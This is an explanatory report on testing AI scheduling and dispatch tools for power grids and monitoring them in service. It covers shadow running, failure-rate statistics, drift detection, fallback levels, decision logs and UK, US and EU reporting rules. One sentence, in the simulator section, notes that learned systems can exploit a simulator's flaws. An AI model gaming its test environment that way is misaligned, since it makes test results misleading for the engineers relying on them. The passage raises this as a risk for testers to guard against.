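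Companies then score the possible impact from 0 to 5 in each of nine categories, such as service loss, safety and damage to equipment. A total of up to 15 counts as low risk, 16 to 30 as medium and 31 or more as high. Adding up the scores can hide a severe impact in one category. A tool that scores 5 for service loss, 5 for safety and 0 for everything else totals 10 and counts as low risk. Jones and colleagues elsewhere give the range of totals as 9 to 45, which implies a minimum of 1 per category. The same tool would then score 17 and count as medium risk. A company could avoid the problem by letting the worst score set a minimum risk level.

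Jones and colleagues treat data as a red flag if it is less than 80% complete or if nobody has checked its accuracy. For a scheduling tool, the 80% threshold looks too low, because the missing 20% could well be the stormy hours when sensors failed.

### Why past data contain too few emergencies

Testers can replay past days and compare the adviser's schedules with those that engineers chose. They should give the adviser only the forecasts that existed at the time.

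Grid records contain very few emergencies to test a model on, because engineers design grids to make emergencies rare. Suppose a dangerous combination, such as a cold, windless week with a large plant out of service, happens on average once every five years. Ten years of records will contain about two examples, and there is a 14% chance that they contain none. If there are two and the developers train the model on one, only one is left for testing. Older records don't help much, because the many batteries and generators added since then have changed how the grid behaves.

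Another weakness of past data, which more years of data wouldn't fix, is that they only show what happened after the decisions people made. If engineers started an extra gas plant before a storm and nothing went wrong, the records can't show what would have happened without that plant. A model trained on many such days could even learn that storms are harmless. Testers need a simulator to find out what the adviser's own schedule would have led to.

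### What a simulator has to reproduce

In *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026), Lucy Yu, the UK government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, suggests creating the "world's most experienced control room operator" by training AI on real operating data and on simulations of extreme cases, such as the Iberian Peninsula blackout.

The blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut off practically all of mainland Spain and Portugal, is a demanding test for any simulator. In the preceding half hour, operators had taken measures against power swings, and these tended to raise voltage. Voltage then rose too high, and power plants disconnected to protect themselves. Some of those plants had been holding voltage down, so it rose further. The grid was not short of generation when the trouble began, and AI is not among the known causes.

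A DC simulator could not reproduce this blackout because it holds voltages fixed. A simulator needs full AC power flow, and it also needs to include the voltage at which each plant disconnects, the delay before it does so, how its reactive power responds to voltage, and the swings in power between regions. Some of these settings belong to small solar plants that the system operator knows little about.

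Small errors in these details can change the outcome. Suppose three groups of plants disconnect at 110%, 111% and 112% of normal voltage, and a disturbance pushes voltage to 110%. If the loss of each group raises voltage by 1.2 percentage points, the first loss takes it to 111.2% and the second to 112.4%, so all three groups disconnect. If each loss adds only 0.8 points, voltage stops at 110.8% and two groups stay connected. A simulator that used 0.8 when the true value was 1.2 would show a minor incident instead of a blackout.

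Learned systems can exploit a simulator's flaws. Engineers can check a simulator by starting it from the state of the grid just before a real disturbance and comparing the result with what followed. They should also keep some disturbances out of the AI's training and use them for testing. An AI adviser trained on the Iberian blackout will probably handle that blackout in a test, even if it would fail in a disturbance it hasn't seen.

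Tools that work together need to be tested together as well as separately. Volta's Grand Optimiser project would use several digital models that work together over different timescales, according to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026). If the day-ahead model's plan relies on a battery being full at 5 pm and the real-time model empties it at 4 pm, both models could pass their own tests and still leave the grid short of power.

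### Shadow running and what a clean record proves

In shadow running, the adviser produces schedules from live data, and these are recorded but nobody acts on them. Live data arrives late, has gaps and sometimes changes format without notice, so this stage reveals faults that tests on tidy archived data miss. The engineers on shift shouldn't see the schedules yet, because the schedules could influence their decisions, and testers would then have no independent decisions to compare them with.

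Whenever the engineers and the adviser seriously disagree, testers have to calculate what would have happened under the adviser's schedule, because an uneventful evening doesn't prove that the adviser was right. Suppose engineers start a 400 MW plant that the adviser would have left off, and the peak passes with 700 MW to spare. Without that plant, only 300 MW would have been left. If the operator needs 500 MW of reserve, the adviser's schedule failed, even though nothing went wrong on the grid.

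A shadow run should last at least a year. Even if the adviser had run in shadow for its whole planned project, it would have missed March and April, when sunshine and mild weather can make demand on the transmission grid very low. The surrounding software will also change during a long test. NESO's roadmap for Volta and three other programmes includes changes to its scheduling and dispatch tools through 2028. After a major change, testers may have to repeat part of the shadow run.

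Even a long run without failures is less reassuring than it sounds. If a tool fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a tool completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded up. After 1,000 such trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about one failure a week for a tool that produces a schedule every half-hour.

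The formula also assumes independent trials, but consecutive half-hours are not independent. Three weeks contain 1,008 half-hours but only 21 days and perhaps four or five spells of weather. If each day counts as one trial, the upper bound is about 13% of days.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those during the test. If emergencies make up 1% of days and the adviser fails in half of them, it still has a 37% chance of getting through 200 days without a failure. NESO would need 30,000 days without a failure, or 82 years, to show by shadow running alone that the adviser fails on fewer than one day in 10,000.

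Simulation has to supply most of the missing evidence. If the adviser handles 3,000 independently chosen storms without a failure, its failure rate in such storms is probably below 0.1%, provided that the simulated storms resemble real ones. Shadow running can then test whether the simulator reproduces ordinary days accurately. If it does, that gives some indirect support for its storm results.

Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever developers retrain the model. The UK government recognises that continuous updates strain the traditional practice of testing a product once before deployment. A workable compromise is to keep a fixed library of past days and simulated emergencies, test every new version on it, and then run that version in shadow mode alongside the old one for a few weeks. Developers must not tune the model to the library, because good results on it would soon be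 poor evidence of how the model will perform in operation.

### From advice to limited control

Once the adviser has passed these tests, engineers can use its schedules as advice, at first on quiet shifts while a colleague still works through the manual process. Testers then need to check whether engineers make better schedules with the adviser than without it. Drills with planted errors can show how often engineers accept a bad schedule.

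A British company can discuss its plans at Ofgem's AI Reg Lab, where an independent panel of AI and regulatory experts examines a real or hypothetical use of AI against Ofgem's guidance. Ofgem reports that fairness, governance, data ethics and privacy came up in the 2025 sessions. The July 2026 lab dealt with AI for investment decisions. AMO's *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, a summary from a trade body for meter operators, concludes from that session that AI should support human decisions and not replace them. That principle is easier to apply to an investment plan than to a voltage emergency. Ofgem also says that taking part in the lab doesn't imply authorisation or endorsement.

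The technical sandbox is meant to add testing in a controlled environment. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation decision* (2026) reports broad support for its objectives, eligibility rules and governance. Respondents also asked for stricter requirements where AI affects critical national infrastructure or operations that the whole system depends on. Energy UK (2026), the industry's trade association, wanted a clear, narrow focus for the pilot, because Ofgem's broad list of aims made it hard to tell what the sandbox would do in practice. A scheduling adviser would be a sensible early case because it matters to the whole grid, yet testers can examine its output without connecting it to any equipment. In September the UK government still described the sandbox as under development.

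The last step is to let the adviser act within tight limits. It might start plants of up to 50 MW by itself, and no more than 200 MW in total, while engineers decide about everything larger. The number of error-free trials it needs first depends on how much harm one error could do. Suppose each automatic decision saves £500 on average. If an error costs £20,000, the arrangement pays for itself as long as fewer than 2.5% of decisions are wrong, and 120 error-free independent trials are enough to show that. If an error could cost £2 million, the limit is 0.025%, and showing that takes 12,000 such trials, which would take more than three years even at ten independent decisions a day.

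Small limits therefore make early automation possible without decades of testing. The company can raise them in steps, with new evidence for each increase, because success with 50 MW plants is weak evidence about 500 MW ones. It should agree in advance what will return the adviser to only giving advice, so that staff don't have to debate this during a shift.

Yu's independent review, *AI deployment in electricity networks* (September 2026), makes recommendations in four areas, one of which is clear governance for increasing autonomy. Yu's interim plan describes autonomy as certain functions running automatically within defined parameters and safety frameworks, which is close to limited active control. It also warns that autonomy without such frameworks introduces new risks. According to Xinhua, the review recommends a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network.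 The centre would especially help smaller companies, which can't each build a simulator that can reproduce a voltage collapse or a cascade of disconnections.

The review's most ambitious proposal is to base grid operation on continuous assessments of risk by 2035, and grid planning by 2036, instead of preparing for fixed worst cases. This could save money, since N-1 security protects against the loss of a line whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. But a risk-based operator might drop that protection whenever a model rates the chance as low enough, and past data is a poor guide to how likely rare failures are. The model estimating these risks would need more testing than the scheduling adviser does. The government plans to respond to the review in its AI energy strategy, due next year according to *Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision*.

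### The cost of waiting

Testing a system for longer delays its benefits as well as its failures. According to Xinhua, the review found that Open Climate Fix's solar forecasts save NESO £30 million a year in reserve costs, so six more months of tests would have cost about £15 million in lost savings. If a major blackout cost £2 billion, the extra tests would have to reduce the chance of one by more than 0.75 percentage points (15 / 2,000) to be worthwhile.

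That is a lot to expect from a few more months of testing a solar forecast. However, holding less reserve produces both the saving and the risk. An operator can therefore show engineers the new forecast early but reduce reserve gradually as the forecast's track record grows. This gives up some of the saving for a year or so, but engineers get a better forecast at once.

Much larger figures appear in the public debate. The Tony Blair Institute's *AI for Climate* argues that AI can cut the cost of a power system still designed around large central power stations. Climate Action's *AI Emerges as Key Tool for Managing Britain’s Clean-Power Transition* (2026) reports the institute's warning that balancing costs could reach £8 billion a year by 2030. That figure is the total cost of balancing, not the amount AI could save, and much of it would come from a shortage of transmission lines, which better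 software can ease but not remove.

Some delays have little to do with safety. Yu drew on about 80 survey submissions and more than 40 discussions with experts, and found that many AI tools remain stuck in trials. The benefits often go to the whole system, while one organisation bears the costs and risks. Companies may also be cautious even with mature technology because nobody has told them what evidence would be enough. More shadow running won't solve either problem. Regulators could help with the first by letting network companies recover the cost of testing, and agreed pass marks would help with the second.

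The opposite danger, which the UK government also raises, is that companies put AI into critical roles before anyone fully understands how it behaves. A short shadow run followed by early use in an advisory role makes sense for tools whose mistakes engineers can easily correct. But if a tool will start power plants or set reserves by itself, another winter of shadow running will often be worth the delay in savings.

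## Monitoring AI in service, logging changes and reporting incidents

An AI tool that passed every test before launch can still get worse in service, because new batteries connect to the grid, sensors fail and suppliers update their software. The operator has to keep measuring the tool's performance and decide in advance what to do if it declines. The operator also needs records good enough to explain a serious mistake.

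### What to measure

CISA advises operators to list their AI components and anything that depends on them, log inputs and outputs, and track performance over time. It doesn't specify indicators for a grid, but these seven would suit most forecasting, dispatch and control tools:

| Indicator | How to measure it | Example of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Input quality | Share of readings that are missing, late or physically impossible | A weather feed arrives an hour late every night |
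| Forecast error | Average and largest error, by weather type and hour | Errors double on foggy mornings |
| Calibration | Share of outcomes inside the stated range | A 90% range contains 80% of outcomes |
| Constraint violations | Number and size of broken limits, before and after repair | More dispatches need repair than last month |
| Refused actions | Share of commands that the safety filter blocks or changes | The controller repeats the same impossible command |
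| Override rate | Share of recommendations that operators reject | One shift rejects ten times as many as another |
| Time in fallback mode | Hours per month and number of switches | Many short switches in one afternoon |

Monthly averages hide problems that affect only a few hours. Suppose a month has 700 ordinary hours with an average error of 400 MW and 20 foggy hours with an average error of 500 MW. If the error in fog doubles to 1,000 MW, the monthly average rises only from 403 to 417 MW.

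A safety filter can also hide a controller's decline. When a filter that blocked 1% of commands in January blocks 6% in June, the grid is relying on it six times as often, even if no line has overloaded.

Companies in Ofgem's sandbox consultation wanted tests to cover whole workflows as far as feasible, not just the model. An operator that uses a forecast to set reserves should therefore also track how often reserves run short and how much unused reserves cost.

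### Testing for drift

Engineers can look for drift in a model's inputs or in its results. Input checks compare recent data with the training data and can give a warning before any forecast fails. But they can also flag harmless changes, such as seasonal ones, so July's temperatures should be compared with past Julys, not the whole year. Result checks are more direct but are possible only once the outcomes are known.

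A 90% forecast interval is a range that should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Over 200 hours, it should contain about 180 outcomes. If the hours are independent, the standard deviation of that count is

√(200 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 4.2

Suppose the interval contained only 165 outcomes, 15 fewer than expected. That shortfall is about 3.5 standard deviations, and a well-calibrated forecast would do this badly only about once in 1,300 checks, so it looks like a strong warning that the forecast is poorly calibrated.

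But forecast errors in consecutive hours are not independent. If fog lingers longer than forecast at 8 am, the forecast for 9 am will probably be wrong too. A single day-ahead forecast also covers 24 hours, so 200 hours include only about eight forecasts.

One correction uses the correlation ρ between one hour's result (inside or outside the interval) and the next. If this correlation fades steadily over the following hours, the standard deviation grows by a factor of about

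√((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.6, the factor is 2 and the standard deviation becomes 8.5. The shortfall of 15 is then only 1.8 standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 26 checks. That justifies examining the model more closely, but not withdrawing it.

Engineers can avoid estimating ρ by treating each day as one observation. In this example, the interval contained 82.5% of outcomes, 7.5 percentage points below target. If the daily share has a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error over eight days is 12 / √8, or 4.2 points, which again makes the shortfall 1.8 standard errors. Over 60 days, the same shortfall would be nearly five standard errors and very hard to attribute to chance. Where bad weather lasts for several days, it is safer to treat each week as one observation.

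If 30 of the 35 misses were shortages of power, the forecast is biased as well as overconfident. An interval that contains 199 of 200 outcomes is too wide and makes the operator pay for unneeded reserve.

To catch a small but lasting rise in error, engineers can use a cumulative sum:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

Here eₜ is the average error on day t and k is slightly above the normal level. Suppose the error is normally 550 MW, k is 600 MW and the alarm sounds when the sum reaches 1,000. If the error rises to 700 MW, the sum grows by 100 a day and sets off the alarm on the tenth day. A single bad day of 1,200 MW adds only 600, which doesn't set off the alarm, and the sum then falls by 50 on each normal day. This is a form of statistical process control, which CISA uses in its monitoring example to find outliers in a maintenance tool's predictions.

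Any of these tests will sometimes give false alarms. An operator that checks 20 combinations of weather and time of day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get one false alarm per round on average. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real drift. Comparing the model with a simple reference forecast for the same hours helps explain an alarm. If both got worse, the weather was probably harder to predict, but if only the AI got worse, the likely cause is the model or its data.

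### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

The same override rate can reflect good or poor performance. Suppose operators reject two of an AI's 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 0.2%. If those were the only two bad ones, both the AI and the operators did very well. But if 20 were bad, the operators accepted at least 18 of them.

The operator can tell the difference by having an engineer recheck a random sample of accepted recommendations. If 18 of the 998 accepted recommendations are bad, a sample of 100 has about an 85% chance of including at least one of them. Approval times and drills with planted errors give further evidence.

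A rising override rate could mean that the model has drifted, that a new procedure conflicts with its advice, or that one shift distrusts it. Recording a short reason for each override helps distinguish these causes, provided that it takes only a click or two.

### From review to withdrawal

The operator should agree on its responses before the first alarm. CISA leaves the thresholds for returning to non-AI systems to each company. A workable scale has four levels:

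| Level | Example of a trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Review | One indicator leaves its usual range | An engineer looks for the cause within a working day, and the tool stays in use |
| Restriction | The warning lasts two weeks or nobody can explain it | The operator holds more reserve, tightens the limits on the tool's actions or uses it only for advice |
| Fallback | Inputs are stale, or an unsafe command gets past the filter | Software or the shift engineer switches to fallback mode at once |
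| Withdrawal | The same failure returns, or the fault is in the model itself | The tool leaves service until a corrected version passes its tests |

The operator can use the drift test to calculate the extra reserve needed at the restriction level. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval that should contain 90% of outcomes but contains only 82.5% is too narrow by a factor of about 1.21. The operator could raise a 1,000 MW reserve based on that interval to about 1,210 MW until engineers find the cause.

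A shift engineer should be able to restrict or stop the tool without asking anyone, but putting it back into service should need approval from someone outside the team that built it.

### Retraining and supplier updates

Ofgem lists robust change control among the things a company's governance may need to cover. For AI, this means giving a version number to everything that can alter a decision, including the neural network, the training data, the settings, the safety filter and the grid model. Otherwise, engineers may restore last month's neural network and still get this month's errors because someone also changed a line rating.

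Once a retrained model has passed its library of test cases and a few weeks of shadow running, the operator can release it to a small part of the fleet first, such as 5% of the batteries for a week.

Supplier updates need the same treatment, so the operator should switch off automatic installation. If an urgent security fix cannot wait for a full test, the operator can install it at once and restrict the tool to giving advice until the tests are complete.

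If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the operator may not be able to block an update, so the contract should let the operator stay on the old version for a fixed period. The operator can also send the same 50 stored cases to the model every morning. If the answers change from one day to the next, someone has probably changed the model. A language model's answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the operator would have to compare average scores instead.

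To reverse a change, the operator needs a complete earlier version that still works with current data formats. CISA recommends maintaining a "known good state" so that staff know when to restore a system from backup. The latest backup isn't always good. If a weather station has sent false readings since March, the April, May and June models were all trained on them, and the last clean version is from February. That version doesn't account for batteries connected since then, so the operator should restore it with tighter limits.

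Under the EU AI Act, retraining a high-risk system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider defined the changes in its original assessment and documentation. A provider that plans monthly retraining should therefore describe the method and its limits from the start.

### A log that can reconstruct one decision

Suppose a line overloads at 17:08 one November evening, three minutes after an AI dispatch tool raised the output of a large battery. An investigator would need a record like this:

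| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and identity | 17:05:00, under the AI's own account |
| Versions | Model 14.2, safety filter 3.1, grid model of 9 November |
| Inputs | Wind forecast from 16:45, and a state estimate from 17:04:50 with two suspect readings |
| Limits in force | Line 12 limited to 400 MW |
| Proposal | Raise the battery from 20 to 80 MW, with a predicted flow of 385 MW on line 12 |
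| Checks | Filter accepted the command, including after any single failure |
| Human action | Engineer opened the proposal at 17:05:04 and approved it at 17:05:11 |
| Command | Sent at 17:05:12, confirmed by the battery a second later |
| Result | Flow on line 12 reached 430 MW at 17:08 |

The prediction was 45 MW too low. The investigator can load the same versions, correct the two suspect readings and rerun the calculation. If the predicted flow rises to about 430 MW, bad measurements caused the error. If it stays at 385 MW, the grid model may be wrong, or something else may have changed after 17:05. The log also shows that the engineer had the proposal open for only seven seconds, too short for a proper check.

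The record must contain the input values themselves, not links to a database, because later corrections may overwrite the original readings. An exact rerun is harder with a language model because engineers usually build some randomness into its answers, as CISA notes. The log therefore has to include the model's response and any documents it retrieved. CISA also wants the log to identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. The AI's account should be able to add entries but not to change or delete them.

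Storage is cheap enough for most dispatch tools to log every decision in full. A tool that makes one decision every five minutes would produce 105,120 records a year, which at 20 megabytes each would fill about 2.1 terabytes. A controller that acts many times a second would produce far more data, so it could save full detail only for the minutes around a disturbance and keep a summary of the rest.

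The best way to test a log is to try to reconstruct a decision from it. Once a month, someone outside the AI team could do this for a randomly chosen decision, using only the records.

### What the rules require

North America already has binding standards on the quality of real-time analysis, written partly in response to the 2003 blackout. NERC's TOP-010 applies to transmission operators and the bodies that balance supply and demand, and IRO-018 applies to reliability coordinators. Both require procedures that include criteria for the quality of real-time data, a way to show operators whether the data meet them, and steps for dealing with problems. Reliability coordinators and transmission operators need similar procedures for the analysis behind their real-time assessments. All these organisations must also have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm processor fails.

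These standards apply to AI without mentioning it. If a learned model does part of a real-time assessment, the operator's criteria must cover the quality of its results. But the standards let each company choose its criteria and don't cover a day-ahead forecast that has drifted. The alarm requirement would detect software that stops, but not necessarily an AI filter that keeps running and hides the wrong alarms.

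CISA's voluntary guidance is more specific about AI. It recommends anomaly detection, an audit trail, regular attempts to break or mislead the system, and review meetings with suppliers and operators. Its example covers a maintenance tool with read-only access to equipment data, so a dispatch tool that sends commands would need more safeguards. For instance, the example's audit trail includes times, inputs and outputs but not model versions, which an investigator would need to repeat a calculation.

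For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act will require automatic logs that help to identify risks and monitor operation. It lists in detail what to record only for remote biometric identification, so grid companies and their suppliers have to decide for themselves what to record. The minimum storage period of six months also looks short, since the final report on the August 2003 blackout appeared almost eight months later. Operators should keep logs for longer and stop any automatic deletion as soon as an incident occurs.

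Providers must collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. This could help them find battery controllers that work well alone but cause swings when they operate together. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

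### Outage reports and near misses

Under the EU Act, serious incidents include AI malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Providers normally have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, but within two days for such a disruption. Operators usually restore power within hours or days, so a blackout may not count as "irreversible", though it might still qualify through the harm it does to people or property. Under the Act, providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, so some grid companies may report blackouts through other channels.

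The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Operators should therefore save a complete copy of the failed version before restoring an earlier one.

In North America, NERC's EOP-004 standard requires companies to report certain events within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day. One trigger is a complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre for 30 minutes or more. An AI system that gave operators poor advice for a month would not meet this trigger, as long as monitoring and control systems kept working and customers did not lose power.

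Mandatory reports are good for counting major failures because companies can't leave out the embarrassing ones. But they don't capture near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. If one in 50 dangerous AI recommendations leads to an outage, a scheme that counts only outages misses the other 49 chances to find the fault.

Aviation shows how near-miss sharing can work. US pilots and controllers can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. But nobody knows how many events go unreported, so a rise in reports may mean more danger or just more willingness to report. Grid operators need both mandatory outage reports and a protected way to share near misses.

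Parts of such a scheme already exist. NERC publishes anonymous lessons from grid events, and CISA points companies to a voluntary scheme for sharing AI cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities. That voluntary scheme is poorly suited to reporting a forecast that drifted without an attack.

No public reporting scheme for grid incidents appears to list AI as a separate contributing cause. The US Department of Energy's incident form has offered causes such as weather, equipment failure, cyber events and operator actions, so an engineer's approval of bad AI advice could be recorded under operator actions. General AI incident databases rely heavily on news reports and would rarely include a near miss in a control room. The lack of recorded AI-related outages is therefore weak evidence that AI has never contributed to an outage.

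techUK, a British technology trade association, holds that governments should add AI to existing incident-reporting frameworks rather than create new ones (Buckley, 2026, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*). That makes sense for grids, because a company shouldn't have to report an outage twice while dealing with it. Existing forms would need only a few extra fields: whether AI was involved, which version, and whether its output was wrong, late, unavailable, or correct but ignored. Companies should be able to answer "unknown" at first, with a deadline for replacing it.

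### Ofgem's work on AI assurance

Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026), a call for input that ran from 17 June to 12 August, asked how energy companies can show that their AI works as intended. Ofgem uses "assurance" to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system meets relevant criteria. Its examples include decision logs, monitoring in use, independent audits and incident reporting.

Early discussions with the industry suggested several gaps, including limited ways to monitor AI performance in real time and no shared view of what counts as enough evidence. Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's Call for Input on AI Assurance* (2026) devotes a chapter to the evidence that Ofgem could expect from companies. According to Buckley, techUK's paper recommends moving from one-off assessments to continuous monitoring.

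The call proposed no new requirements. Ofgem planned to announce the outcome in autumn 2026 and, if the case for guidance was strong, to hold a formal consultation in early 2027. Ofgem is now consulting on a proposal to introduce good practice guidance, under the title *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*. This appears to be the follow-up, which would mean that Ofgem found the case strong enough to continue.

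Good practice guidance would leave companies free to choose their own methods, as Ofgem's existing AI guidance does. It would be more useful if it included a common set of indicators and a minimum set of records to log. Ofgem could then compare companies, and a small network operator would know which records to ask its supplier for.
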